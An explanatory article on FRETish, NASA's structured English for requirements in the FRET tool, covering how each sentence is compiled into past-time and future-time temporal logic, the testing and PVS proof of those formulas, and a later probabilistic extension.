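# Anastasia Mavridou and co-authors on turning structured English requirements into temporal logic

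## What a sentence in FRETish means

Engineers mostly use English to write requirements, which state what a system must do. The tools that check a design against its requirements accept only formulas of mathematical logic, and it is often unclear which formula an English sentence stands for. Anastasia Mavridou, a researcher with the company KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on this problem with Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Thomas Pressburger and Johann Schumann, also at Ames. They developed FRETish, a restricted English in which each sentence has one fixed meaning, and a procedure that turns each sentence into formulas. They published this work first in 2020, at the requirements engineering conference REFSQ, and then in a journal, as *Automated formalization of structured natural language requirements* (2021), with Giannakopoulou as first author both times.

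Engineers write FRETish in FRET, NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which explains each sentence and translates it into temporal logic formulas. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists aerospace, robotics and medical devices among the fields that use the tool.

Even a simple English sentence can be ambiguous. In *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, Mavridou uses an example from a set of test problems by the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, which says that an autopilot shall go from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. This requirement could apply whenever the pilot is in control, or only at the moment the pilot takes over. Both readings are natural, and a design can satisfy one while violating the other.

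A definition of FRETish has to answer such questions in advance. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) defines the language's meaning in exact mathematical terms. Its co-authors include Giannakopoulou and Pressburger but not Mavridou.

### Traces and temporal operators

A trace is one run of a system, represented as a sequence of states at discrete time points 0, 1, 2, up to a last point. At each point, a statement about the system, such as "the autopilot is engaged", is either true or false. Conrad and colleagues grant that continuous time may sometimes be more accurate, but it makes a word like "next" hard to define, and a trace would then have to include a notion of computational step.

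The 2020 paper gives a ten-point trace small enough to check by hand. The trace involves a mode of the system, a condition and a response.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | ● | ● | ● | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Condition | | | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| Response | | | ● | | | | | ● | ● | ● |

Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other points of the trace to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Four of them concern the future. *Next* p holds at a point if p holds one point later. *Eventually* p holds if p holds now or at some later point, and *always* p holds if p holds now and at every later point. p *until* q holds if q holds now or at some later point, and p holds at every point from now until just before that one.

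Each operator has a past-time counterpart. *Previous* p means that p held at the point before, so it is always false at point 0, which has no earlier point. *Once* p means that p holds now or held at some earlier point. *Historically* p means that p holds now and has held at every earlier point. *p since q* means that q holds now or held at some earlier point, and that p has held at every point after that one, up to and including the present.

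Metric temporal logic adds time bounds. "Once condition" is true at point 9 of the trace because the condition held at points 2 and 3. "Once condition, at most three steps back" is false there because the window covers only points 6 to 9. FRET translates a requirement into both a future-time formula, which is evaluated at the first point of a trace, and a past-time formula, which is evaluated at the last.

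### The six fields

A FRETish sentence has six fields in a fixed order. Conrad and colleagues give an example that uses all six. In ordinary English, it says that an aircraft in flight must raise a warning within 3 seconds of entering the hazard zone around an intruder, which extends 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically. The FRETish version breaks down as follows.

| Field | Words in the example | If the writer leaves it out |
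|---|---|---|
| Scope | In flight mode | The requirement covers the whole trace |
| Condition | when horizontal_distance ≤ 250 & vertical_distance ≤ 50 | The obligation begins where the scope begins |
| Component | the aircraft | Mandatory |
| Shall | shall | Mandatory |
| Timing | within 3 seconds | "Eventually" |
| Response | satisfy warning_alert | Mandatory |

The component identifies the part of the system that must meet the requirement, but it doesn't affect whether a trace satisfies the sentence. The response is a true-or-false expression with no temporal operators, so only the scope, condition and timing specify when it must hold.

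Newcomers can misread two of these conventions. By default, "the system shall satisfy R" means only that R must be true at some point in the run, though the writer may have meant throughout. And "when" opens a condition, whereas "when in" followed by a mode opens a scope. This difference matters in Mavridou's tutorial, where a requirement concerns the roll angle "at the time of roll hold mode engagement". The first attempts put the engagement into a condition. The version that works makes the mode the scope: when in roll_hold_mode, the autopilot shall immediately satisfy "if abs(roll_angle) > 30 then roll_hold_reference = 30".

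The form of a sentence's formula depends only on the types of its fields. In 2020 FRETish offered 8 scopes, 2 options for the condition (present or absent) and 7 timings: immediately, always, never, eventually, within a duration, for a duration and after a duration. The response has only one type, so there were 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 combinations. Mavridou and her co-authors call each combination a template key. For instance, the key [in, null, always] covers every sentence that says a system shall always satisfy something in some mode. "Null" means the condition is absent, and "regular" means it is present. Three timings added later (next, until and before) brought the total to 8 × 2 × 10 = 160.

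### Meaning as intervals

The authors defined the intended meaning of each key in Real-Time Graphical Interval Logic (RTGIL), a notation that draws temporal statements as intervals on a time line. FRET shows users a similar diagram. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes the diagram for a requirement on an autopilot in roll hold mode. A grey box marks the stretches in which the mode holds, and a green band across the box marks where the response must be true. One diagram can be nested inside another to combine their meanings. For example, an interval in the diagram for "when the condition holds" can contain the whole diagram for "eventually".

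The scope of a FRETish sentence selects one or more intervals of a trace. Within each interval, the condition determines the triggers, which are the points where the obligation starts. The timing determines where the response must hold relative to those triggers. The sentence is true of the trace only if the response holds where required in every interval.

The eight scopes pick out these points on the example trace:

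| Scope | Points |
|---|---|
| Global (no scope given) | 0–9 |
| In mode | 0–2 and 6–9 |
| Not in mode | 3–5 |
| Before mode | None, since the mode already holds at point 0 |
| After mode | 3–9 |
| Only in mode | 3–5, with the requirement negated |
| Only before mode | 0–9, with the requirement negated |
| Only after mode | 0–2, with the requirement negated |

A trigger is a point in the interval at which the condition becomes true after being false, or the first point of the interval if the condition is already true there. If there is no condition, the first point of the interval is the only trigger. In the example trace, the condition holds at points 2 and 3, and the first mode interval ends between them. Under "in mode", the trigger is point 2, where the condition becomes true. Under "not in mode", the trigger is point 3, because the condition is already true when that interval starts.

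Conrad and colleagues define the timings essentially as follows, where t is a trigger and d is a duration in time steps.

| Timing | What an interval must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The response is true at every trigger |
| Next | It is true at t + 1, if t + 1 is in the interval |
| Always | It is true from the first trigger to the end of the interval |
| Never | It is false from the first trigger to the end of the interval |
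| Eventually | It is true at some point from the last trigger to the end of the interval |
| Within d | It is true at some point from t to t + d, if t + d is in the interval |
| For d | It is true at every point from t to t + d that is in the interval |
| After d | It is false from t to t + d and true at t + d + 1, as far as the interval reaches |
| Until a stop condition | It is true from t to the point before the next stop, or to the end of the interval if no stop comes |
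| Before a stop condition | If a stop comes after t, the response is true at t or later but before the stop |

For "always", it is enough to check the requirement from the first trigger, since a response that holds from there to the end also covers all later triggers. For "eventually", only the last trigger has to be checked, because a response after it also comes after every earlier one.

With the scope "in mode" and no condition, the intervals are 0–2 and 6–9, and the triggers are points 0 and 6. "Always" is false because the response is missing at points 0, 1 and 6. "Eventually" is true because the response occurs at point 2 in the first interval and at points 7 to 9 in the second. "Within 1" is false because it must hold in both intervals, and the first has no response at point 0 or 1. The second would pass, with a response at point 7.

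Adding the condition changes "always" from false to true, although the system's behaviour is the same. The only trigger in the first interval is point 2, which is also the interval's last point, so "always" requires the response only at that point, where it is true. The second interval contains no trigger, so it passes by default.

### Hard cases

In FRETish, a "when" condition triggers the requirement only at points where the condition becomes true. With global scope, "when condition the system shall immediately satisfy response" is true of the example trace because point 2 is the only trigger and the response holds there. If the requirement applied at every point where the condition holds, the sentence would be false, because the response does not hold at point 3.

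In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues at NASA and KBR needed to require that a real aircraft design stay in wing-borne mode as long as its airspeed is above 90 knots. The obvious wording, that when the aircraft is in that mode and above that speed it shall at the next time point be in that mode, is too weak. In FRETish, it constrains only the one time point after both conditions become true together, and the aircraft is free to leave the mode afterwards. They instead moved the "if" into the response, so that the vehicle shall always satisfy that, if it was in wing-borne mode and above 90 knots at the previous time point, it is still in wing-borne mode.

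Pressburger (2022), in *FRET Tutorial*, also moves the "if" into the response, but for the opposite reason. The requirement "If altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude" is too strong because "always" runs from the trigger to the end of the scope. The autopilot would have to hold its altitude long after the pilot had switched the function off.

Needing a workaround for something this common was a weakness of the language. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added the keyword "whenever", which triggers a requirement at every point where its condition is true. Together with a new field for probabilities, this increased the number of keys from 160 to 560.

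When a mode occurs twice, the scope of "after mode" starts when the *first* stretch of the mode ends and runs to the end of the trace. On the example trace, that gives points 3–9, including the four points at which the system is back in the mode. A footnote in the 2020 paper explains this, but later papers still repeat the usual explanation that the requirement applies strictly after the last point at which the mode holds. Under that explanation, the requirement would apply to no points on the example trace, because the mode still holds at point 9. Anyone who relies on it will sometimes get the wrong verdict.

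A deadline can fall beyond the end of the scope, in which case "within" imposes no requirement. If the aircraft in the warning example enters the hazard zone two time steps before flight mode ends, a three-step deadline falls outside the scope, so the sentence doesn't require an alert. "For" still applies to whatever points remain, and "eventually" still requires a response before the scope ends. As a result, "within 3" can be true near the end of a scope when "eventually" is false, even though in everyday English anything that happens within three seconds happens eventually. For example, under "not in mode" with no condition, the interval is 3–5 and contains no response. "Within 3" is true because its deadline, 3 + 3, is point 6, which is outside the interval, while "eventually" is false because no response occurs in the interval.

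If a requirement's condition never occurs in an interval, the requirement is trivially true there, as it was for points 6–9. If the requirement has no condition, the start of the interval is a trigger. An empty scope also makes the requirement trivially true, but the published definition appears to contain a mistake. Conrad and colleagues wrote it so that a trace with an empty scope fails, but when discussing the implementation they treat such a trace as trivially satisfying the requirement.

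An "only" scope imposes the negated requirement outside the stretch that the sentence mentions, and nothing inside it. Negation turns "eventually" into "always not", and "always" into "eventually not". "Only in landing mode shall the system eventually satisfy landing_gear_down", one of the tutorial examples, therefore means that the gear is never down outside landing mode. Requiring the system to lower the gear in landing mode takes a second sentence. Replacing "eventually" with "always" weakens the requirement, because the gear may then be down for most of the time outside landing mode, as long as it is up at one point in each stretch outside it.

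## How a sentence becomes a past-time and a future-time formula

In their 2020 paper, Giannakopoulou, Pressburger, Mavridou and Schumann have FRET generate two formulas for each requirement, one that uses only past operators and one that uses only future operators. They do this because analysis tools differ in what they accept. Some, such as CoCoSim, which checks models built in the engineering software Simulink, may not support formulas that mix the two.

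Past-time formulas also suit runtime monitors, programs that watch a running system and report when it breaks a requirement. A monitor has access only to what has happened so far, which is all a past-time formula depends on. Conrad and colleagues studied the past-time formulas because they ultimately wanted to guarantee the correctness of monitors for autonomous systems. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) connected FRET to a runtime monitoring system called Copilot.

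The developers wrote a fragment for each field type and a procedure that combines them into formulas. Writing every formula by hand would have required 320 formulas for the 160 template keys, plus 32 more for each new timing (two for every combination of scope and condition). With the procedure, a new timing needs only its own fragments, which combine with all the existing scopes, and a correction to one fragment carries over to every key that uses it.

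### Building the past-time formula

The formulas below use Y for "previous", O for "once", H for "historically" and S for "since". O[0,2] p means p holds now or held one or two points ago, and Y³ p means p held exactly three points ago. The formula p SI q ("since inclusive") is like p S q, but also requires p to hold at the point where q held.

The example is the aircraft warning requirement from the previous section. If M stands for flight mode, C for the hazard condition and A for the warning alert, the requirement reads "in M, when C, the aircraft shall within 3 seconds satisfy A."

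The construction starts with the scope. It needs one formula that is true where a scope interval begins and another that is true where the interval has ended:

```
first = ¬Y true
left  = M ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬M)
right = ¬M ∧ Y M
```

"First" is true only at point 0, the one point without a predecessor. "Left" is true where flight mode begins, including at point 0 if the aircraft is already flying. "Right" is true one point after flight mode ends, because a past-time formula can't identify the mode's last point until the mode is over. A scope interval therefore includes its left endpoint and excludes its right one.

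The other scopes differ only in their endpoints:

| Scope | Left endpoint | Right endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Point 0 | None |
| In mode | Each start of the mode | Each point just after the mode ends |
| Not in mode, only in mode | Each start of a stretch without the mode | Each point where the mode starts again |
| Before mode | Point 0 | First start of the mode |
| After mode | Point just after the mode first ends | None |
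| Only before mode | First start of the mode | None |
| Only after mode | Point 0 | Point just after the mode first ends |

The trigger formula comes next. It covers a condition that becomes true and one that already holds at the left endpoint:

```
trigger = (C ∧ Y ¬C) ∨ (C ∧ left)
```

The timing then determines what Conrad and colleagues call the core formula. The core formulas below are for six of the timings, when the requirement has a condition. "Untriggered" abbreviates ¬C SI left, which means the condition has been false since the interval began.

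| Timing | Core formula |
|---|---|
| Immediately | trigger → response |
| Next | Y trigger → (response ∨ left) |
| Always | untriggered ∨ (response SI trigger) |
| Eventually | untriggered ∨ ¬(¬response SI trigger) |
| For d | O[0,d] trigger → (untriggered ∨ response) |
| Within d | Yᵈ(trigger ∧ ¬response) → O[0,d−1](left ∨ response) |

For the warning requirement, the core formula is:

```
core = Y³(trigger ∧ ¬A) → O[0,2](left ∨ A)
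```

If there was a trigger three points ago and no alert at that point, there must have been an alert at one of the three points since. The formula also holds if there was a left endpoint instead of an alert, because a trigger that came before the interval began lies outside it, and its deadline doesn't count.

The base formula imposes the core formula on a whole interval. It applies at the right endpoint, steps back one point into the interval, and requires the core formula to hold at every point from there back to the left endpoint:

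```
base = right → Y(O left → (core SI left))
```

"Eventually" is an exception because the base formula tests its core formula only once, at the end of the interval. This is because the core formula would be false at any trigger where the response had not yet come, even if it came later.

Finally, the general formula imposes the base formula on the entire trace. Since the base formula only applies at a right endpoint, it misses an interval that is still open when the trace ends. A second clause covers that case:

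```
open    = O left → (core SI left)
formula = H(base ∨ first) ∧ ((¬right SI left) → open)
```

The part before the last arrow is true if an interval has begun and has not yet ended. For the three scopes without a right endpoint (global, after mode and only before mode), "open" is the whole formula. Conrad and colleagues' equation for this step has "before" where "only before" should be, because their list of endpoints gives "before" a right endpoint.

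The exemption for point 0 matters for "before mode" when the mode holds from the start. The right endpoint is then at point 0, where "previous" is always false, so the base formula is false too. Without the exemption, a trace with an empty scope would violate the requirement.

The "only" scopes need one more change, because putting "not" in front of the finished formula doesn't always negate the requirement correctly. The procedure instead negates the response and swaps the timing for its counterpart. "Always" swaps with "eventually", "within" with "for", and "until" with "before", while "immediately" and "next" stay the same. For example, "Only in flight mode, the aircraft shall raise an alert within 3 seconds" means that there must be no alert for the first 3 seconds of each stretch outside flight mode.

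### The warning requirement on a trace

An example trace has one point per second, from 0 to 11, and the aircraft is in flight mode at points 2 to 9. "Left" is true only at point 2 and "right" only at point 10. An intruder enters the hazard zone at point 4 and stays in the zone, so point 4 is the only trigger.

The core formula can be false only at point 7, three points after the trigger, where it requires an alert at point 4, 5, 6 or 7. If the alert comes at 6, the core formula is true throughout the interval, so the base formula is true at point 10. At every other point the base formula is true because "right" is false. The second clause adds no constraint because the interval has ended, and the trace satisfies the requirement.

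If the first alert comes at point 8, the core formula is false at point 7. That makes the base formula false at point 10, so the trace violates the requirement, even though the aircraft raised an alert while still in flight.

Suppose the intruder enters at point 8 and the aircraft never raises an alert. The core formula is false at point 11, but neither clause tests it there because the interval ended at point 9. The trace therefore satisfies the requirement, which agrees with the rule that "within" imposes no obligation when its deadline falls outside the scope.

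The verdicts are the same if the recording stops at point 9, with the aircraft still in flight. "Right" is then never true, so the second clause requires the core formula to hold at every point from 9 back to 2.

The core formula includes the left endpoint to handle cases such as a second flight that starts at point 11. Point 11 is now inside a scope interval, and the trigger at 8, from the first flight, is exactly three points back. Without the exception for "left", the formula would count that trigger's missed deadline against the second flight. If the intruder is still in the zone, point 11 is itself a trigger and starts a new three-second deadline.

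### SALT and the future-time formula

The procedure first writes these formulas in SALT, the Structured Assertion Language for Temporal logic. A SALT tool then translates them into the input format of nuXmv, a program that checks models of a system against formulas. In SALT, whoever writes a formula must state how to treat a boundary. "Inclusive" and "exclusive" specify whether the boundary point itself counts. "Required" means that the boundary must occur. With "optional", a constraint applies only if the boundary occurs, while with "weak" it applies either way. The end of an "in mode" scope has to be weak, since the system may stay in the mode forever.

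SALT also has operators for "before", "after" and "between", and the future-time formulas rely heavily on them. In past-time expressions, these operators produce a mixture of past and future operators, which the developers wanted to avoid. The past-time construction therefore spells out its intervals with endpoints and "since".

The future-time formulas are similar but simpler. In the version that Mavridou and colleagues adapted from the 2021 journal paper, the endpoints shift by one point because a future-time formula can refer to the next point but not to the previous one. In the flight trace, the formula detects the start of flight mode at point 1, where the mode is false but about to become true, and the end at point 9, where the mode is true but about to become false. A mode that already holds at point 0 has no earlier point from which to detect its start, so the formula needs a separate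 clause for it, whereas the past-time formula's special case is at the end of the trace.

Conditions work the same way. With X for "next", G for "always" and F for "eventually", the warning requirement without its scope has this future-time form on an endless trace:

```
G((¬C ∧ X C) → X F[≤3] A) ∧ (C → F[≤3] A)
```

The first part covers every later entry into the hazard zone, and the second covers an intruder who is inside it from the start.

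In 2020 the developers focused on finite traces, for which the future-time formula must not require anything beyond the last point. They noted that a very simple modification would produce formulas for infinite traces. Conrad and colleagues credit the journal paper by Giannakopoulou and colleagues with adding this support to FRET. The change affects only the future-time formulas, because an infinite trace has no last point at which to evaluate a past-time one. In their infinite-trace version, Mavridou and colleagues replace the right endpoint with "false" wherever a scope runs to the end of the trace, because that endpoint is never reached. The functions they adapted from the journal paper also cover "next", "until" and "before".

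### The cost of composition

Formulas assembled from general-purpose parts can be much longer than necessary. The past-time formula for the warning requirement, written out in full, contains the hazard condition twelve times, although it appears only once in the sentence. The trigger formula has three copies. Expanding core SI left into core S (left ∧ core) doubles that to six. The core formula appears in both the base formula and the clause for open intervals, which makes twelve.

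FRET leaves SI unexpanded for analysis tools that support it directly. For AP-004a, a Lockheed Martin autopilot requirement that combines a mode with a condition, this cut the formula to less than a third of its expanded length.

In the 2020 paper, Giannakopoulou and her co-authors also compared the generated formulas for the Lockheed Martin problems with equivalent ones they wrote by hand from the original English. Writing by hand was difficult and error-prone for elaborate template keys, but for simple keys the handwritten formulas could be significantly shorter. They therefore built a rewriting engine that simplifies the generated formulas using the laws of Boolean algebra and temporal logic. For example, the construction turns a global "always" into O first → (response SI first). Every trace has a first point, so this is equivalent to H response.

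The engine could not simplify everything. AP-003b is the requirement about the roll angle at the moment when roll hold mode engages, and its key is [in, null, immediately]. The general construction gives it both clauses, with all their endpoints. But without a condition, the only trigger in each interval is the interval's first point, so a much shorter formula is equivalent:

```
H(left → response)
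```

The developers could not find rewriting rules to turn the long formula into the short one, so they added a special case to the generation algorithm. This makes the method somewhat less uniform but produces a formula that an engineer can read.

### Adding probabilities

A perception system with machine-learning components and imperfect sensors will sometimes miss things, so it often can't meet a requirement to detect every obstacle. In December 2025, Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETish to cover requirements with a probability. One example, from the aerospace company RTX, requires that in automatic take-off mode, whenever something intrudes on the runway, the sensor selection component detect the intrusion at the next time point with probability greater than 0.99.

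Mavridou and her co-authors considered three places in the sentence for the probability. One was directly before the response, where it would apply to an expression with no temporal content. Such an expression is either true or false at a given point, so its probability is always 0 or 1, and a bound like 0.99 has no use.

If the probability came at the start of the sentence, it would apply to the whole requirement, including its condition. This would rule out requirements of the form "if A happens, then with probability at least 0.9, B eventually happens". It would also make some requirements far too easy to satisfy. If an intrusion occurs in only one take-off out of a thousand, a detector that never works would still satisfy the requirement in 99.9% of take-offs, because those take-offs have no intrusion to detect.

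They therefore put the probability just before the timing, where it covers only the timing and the response. The detector then has to reach the required probability in the cases where an intrusion occurs. Engineers can still write requirements where the probability applies to the entire requirement, by using a sentence with neither scope nor condition.

The target logic is PCTL*, short for Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic Star. Its models allow several possible futures from each state, whereas ordinary temporal logic evaluates a formula on a single trace. The operator P bounds the probability that the future from a state satisfies a formula. For example, P>0.99[φ] is true in a state if that probability is greater than 0.99 for φ. FRET writes the formulas in the format of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, which other tools also read.

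The placement of the probability changed the order in which the formula has to be built. The procedure first builds the formula for the timing and confines it to the scope interval. It wraps the result in P with the stated bound, or with a bound of 1 if the sentence gives no probability. It then adds the condition and the left endpoint of the scope around that formula. SALT can't process the P operator, so a placeholder represents the inner formula until SALT has processed the outer parts. Finally, the procedure wraps the whole formula in another P with probability 1.

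The "whenever" condition, which the same extension introduced, gives much simpler formulas than a condition that has to become true. Another RTX requirement says that whenever there is an intrusion (Q), the detector shall with probability > 0.9999 report it (D) within 10 time steps. FRET translates it as:

```
P≥1[G(Q → P>0.9999[F≤10 D])]
```

If the requirement used "upon" (a synonym of "when") instead of "whenever", the formula would need one part for intrusions that begin during the run and another for an intrusion at the start. "Whenever" can also require something to happen repeatedly without end. If the condition is always true, "whenever" combined with "eventually" requires a response after every point of the trace, while "upon" would require only one.

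Mavridou and colleagues count 560 template keys in the extended language: the original 160, 80 for "whenever" without a probability, and 320 with a probability. The last figure is hard to reconstruct, because eight scopes, three condition types (absent, "upon" and "whenever") and ten timings give only 240 such keys. Mavridou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

FRETish can't express a probability inside another probability. It also can't express a time window that opens after a delay, because "within" always starts counting at the trigger. For example, it can't express the requirement that the probability of a queue filling up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now be less than 0.1.

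## How the formulas were checked against the intended meaning

A requirement written in FRET can go wrong in three ways. The formula may not match the defined meaning of the sentence. The past-time and future-time formulas may disagree, so that two analysis tools give different results for the same requirement. Or both formulas may be correct, but the sentence may not mean what its author intended.

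Testing, model checking and mathematical proof can find errors in the formulas but not in the English sentence, because FRET has no other record of what the author wanted. People have to check the sentence themselves, and FRET helps only by providing explanations and a simulator.

### Testing on generated traces

The developers built a test framework alongside the formulas. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe one module that generates traces and another, the oracle, that determines whether a requirement should be true of each trace. A third evaluates the formulas and compares the results with the oracle's, and a fourth checks whether the past-time and future-time formulas agree.

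Even with only a mode, a condition and a response, there are about two million traces of seven points (2²¹) and about 550 billion of 13 points. The developers therefore generated traces that were likely to expose mistakes, mostly at the edges of intervals. The generator starts with a trigger and places a mode interval around it, so that the trigger falls at the start of the interval, one point later, in the middle or at the end. It can add a second trigger, and it can add a second mode interval so that a deadline falls inside either interval, on its boundary, in the gap between them or after both. It then places the responses in every possible arrangement relative to each mode interval, such as ending before it, overlapping it or starting with it.

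A constraint solver then computed every trace that fits these rules, for three settings:

| Last point of the trace | Duration in the timing field | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1,908 |
| 9 | 4 | 12,562 |
| 12 | 4 | 32,717 |

To catch types of difficult cases they might have overlooked, the developers added 60,000 random traces with points from 0 to 12. Each trace had a random duration and up to three intervals for the mode, the condition and the response.

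The oracle works directly with intervals and never uses the generated formula. For "in mode, the system shall within 1 step satisfy the response", it finds the mode intervals, which are 0–2 and 6–9 in the ten-point trace from the first section. It shortens the first interval to 0–1, the time allowed, and checks whether any response interval overlaps it. The response holds only at point 2 and at points 7–9, so the oracle returns false.

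To test the formulas, the framework writes the trace as a small model for nuXmv, in which every signal has a fixed value at each point. The model checker evaluates both formulas on it, and the framework reports any result that differs from the oracle's. A mistake in a formula can go unnoticed only if the oracle makes the same mistake on every trace that would expose it. That is unlikely for a slip in the logic, but more likely for a misunderstanding of what a field should mean, because the same group wrote the formulas and the oracle.

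The check for agreement between the two formulas doesn't use individual traces. It leaves the mode, condition and response free to take any values and asks nuXmv whether this can ever be false:

```
G(last → past-time formula) ↔ future-time formula
```

The left side means that the past-time formula is true at the last point. For ten-point traces, the check covers all of the roughly one billion possibilities. But it applies only to the chosen trace length and duration, and two formulas that share a mistake will pass.

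### A deadline that kept moving

The developers were experts in temporal logic, but they still needed the framework to find subtle errors. One was in the past-time formula for "within" with a condition. If R is the response and n the time limit, the original core formula was:

```
((¬R ∧ ¬left) S (¬R ∧ trigger)) → O[0,n−1] trigger
```

The formula requires that if a trigger has not yet had a response, there must have been a trigger fewer than n points ago. This works for a single trigger. With n = 4 and a trigger at point 1, the formula becomes false at point 5 if no response has come, because the trigger is then four points back.

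The framework found a trace on which the formula was true even though the requirement was violated. The scope was global, the limit was 4, and the condition triggered the requirement at points 1 and 4. The first trigger required a response by point 5, but none came by then.

As an illustration, suppose the response comes at point 7. That is in time for the second trigger but too late for the first.

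| Point | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a trigger still waiting for a response? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Triggers in the last four points | 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Original formula | True | True | True | True | True |
| Corrected formula | True | **False** | True | True | True |

At point 5, the original formula should be false because of the trigger at point 1. But it is true, because it requires only *some* recent trigger, and the one at point 4 is recent enough. In the warning example, with its 3-second limit, an intruder that left and re-entered the hazard zone every 3 seconds would keep resetting the deadline, so the aircraft would never have to raise an alert.

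The corrected formula looks back exactly n points:

```
Yⁿ(trigger ∧ ¬R) → O[0,n−1](left ∨ R)
```

This checks each trigger separately at its own deadline. The formula is false at point 5 because a trigger occurs at point 1 and no response occurs at points 2 to 5. It is true at point 8 because a trigger occurs at point 4 and a response occurs at point 7.

The core formulas that Conrad and colleagues list still use the original pattern when a requirement has no condition. The pattern is harmless in this case because the only trigger in each scope interval is its first point, so no later trigger can hide it.

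### The machine-checked proof

Tests leave most traces unchecked, so Esther Conrad, Laura Titolo and Aaron Dutle set out to prove the past-time formulas correct, together with Giannakopoulou and Pressburger from the original FRET group. They used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. As far as they knew, nobody had formalized a structured natural language in a theorem prover before.

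Mavridou and her co-authors first needed a definition of FRETish that PVS could work with. The original definition used RTGIL diagrams, and nobody maintained the program for checking those any more. Their new definition represents each signal as an ordered list of intervals. In the ten-point trace, the mode is the list [0,2], [6,9] and the condition is the list [2,3].

The fields then become operations on these lists. A scope selects intervals. When a condition interval overlaps a scope interval, the trigger is the later of their starting points. The meaning of a timing is the set of intervals that satisfy it, and the meaning of a whole requirement is the set of traces that satisfy it.

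The main theorem is that, for every FRETish requirement in the 160-key language, a finite trace satisfies the requirement if and only if the generated past-time formula is true at the trace's last point. Unlike the tests, the theorem holds for traces of any length and for any duration in the timing field.

A separate proof for each of the 160 keys would have taken far too long, so Conrad and colleagues divided the work in the same way as the formula construction:

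- One lemma shows that the trigger formula is true at exactly the points that the definition counts as triggers.
- Another shows that leaving out the condition is equivalent to writing the condition "true", so the proofs don't have to treat that case separately.
- A theorem about timings shows, for each of the ten timings, that the base formula is true exactly when the interval satisfies the timing.
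- The main theorem then extends this result from one interval to the whole trace, with a case for each of the eight scopes.

The proof for "always" illustrates the timing cases. Its core formula is "untriggered ∨ (response SI trigger)". If an interval has no trigger, "untriggered" is true at every point, and the requirement is also trivially true. If there is a trigger, "untriggered" covers the points before it, and from then on the response must hold. Unlike with "within", a later trigger can't hide a failure, because the core formula must be true at every point of the interval, and it is false at any point after the first trigger where the response is missing.

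Because of this structure, adding a new timing or scope requires only one new lemma. Conrad and colleagues still describe the effort as considerable, and they thought it essential to start from a definition that testing had already cleared of major errors.

The theorem also helps settle the problem with empty scopes from the first section. On a trace where flight mode never occurs, the generated formula for an "in flight mode" requirement is true. Under the printed definition, the trace violates the requirement, which would make the theorem false. In the proof, the trace satisfies the requirement, so the mistake is probably only in the printed definition.

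The proof shows that the formulas match the new definition, but that definition must also match what FRET's developers intended. To check this, Conrad and colleagues ran an executable version of the PVS definition on 10,000 test cases that FRET generated, each with a requirement, a trace and the oracle's verdict. They don't say how many of the results matched the oracle's verdicts.

While working on the proof, they found two mistakes in the 2021 journal paper's description of the algorithm. FRET's code was correct in both places, but anyone who reimplemented the method from the paper would have copied the mistakes.

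One error was that the formula for "eventually" lacked the clause that limits it to cases where a scope interval has begun. For example, the requirement "after landing mode, when C, the system shall eventually satisfy R" should be trivially true in a run where the aircraft never enters landing mode, because the scope is empty. Without the clause, the formula is false in such a run if C becomes true and R never follows. The code included the clause, but inside a call to another function, where it was easy to overlook. The developers restructured that part of the code so that it visibly matches the algorithm.

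The other mistake was that the formula for the first start of a mode left out the case where the mode already holds at point 0. In the ten-point trace, an "only before mode" requirement should apply to all ten points. With the mistake, its scope interval would never begin, so the requirement would have no effect.

The proof covers only the algorithm as written in PVS, whereas FRET is a JavaScript program that passes its formulas through SALT. Conrad and colleagues know of no proof that SALT preserves the meaning of the formulas it translates. The tests do cover this step, because they evaluate SALT's output.

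The theorem also does not cover future-time formulas or infinite traces. Conrad and colleagues planned to extend it by proving that the past-time and future-time formulas agree on finite traces of any length. No such proof appears to have followed, nor one for infinite traces. The 2020 equivalence check extends the result to future-time formulas, but only for the trace lengths and durations checked so far.

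### Checking the probabilistic formulas

The proof predates the probability field and the "whenever" condition, so Mavridou and colleagues needed a new way to check formulas that use them. Because a single trace can't show whether a probability is high enough, they tested the formulas on discrete-time Markov chains, models that move from state to state with fixed probabilities.

Their generator chooses a random length for the chain and random intervals for the mode, the condition, the stop condition and the response. Within each response interval, the chain branches into states where the response is true and states where it is false. The generator then assigns random probabilities to the transitions. PRISM evaluates the formula on the finished chain, and the framework compares the result with that of a probabilistic oracle.

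This oracle lists every path through the chain, which is possible because the chains have no loops except that the final states repeat forever. It uses FRET's existing oracle to discard the paths that would violate the requirement if its probability were left out. For each remaining path, it multiplies the transition probabilities from the trigger to the point where the response is complete, and compares the product with the bound in the requirement.

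This last step seems incomplete as published. A probability bound in a requirement applies to the total probability of all successful paths, but the algorithm compares each path with the bound separately. Suppose a response must come within two steps with probability at least 0.7. If it comes after one step with probability 0.6 and after two with probability 0.2, the total is 0.8 and the requirement is true, even though neither path reaches 0.7 alone. Mavridou and colleagues don't describe a step that adds the probabilities, so unless their code contains one, the oracle gives the wrong result for chains like this.

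Mavridou and colleagues generated over 7,000 models and tested all 560 template keys. The tests exposed enough problems that the team had to analyse more than 220 results. One error came from SALT's options for the end of a scope. The developers had written "optional" where they needed "weak", so an "in mode" requirement imposed nothing if the mode never ended. For example, such a requirement would not have constrained a runway detector in a run where the aircraft stayed in take-off mode. The two versions look almost the same, and the team notes that a manual review could easily have missed the difference. The random chains are well suited to finding this error because their final states repeat forever, so a mode that holds in a final state never ends.

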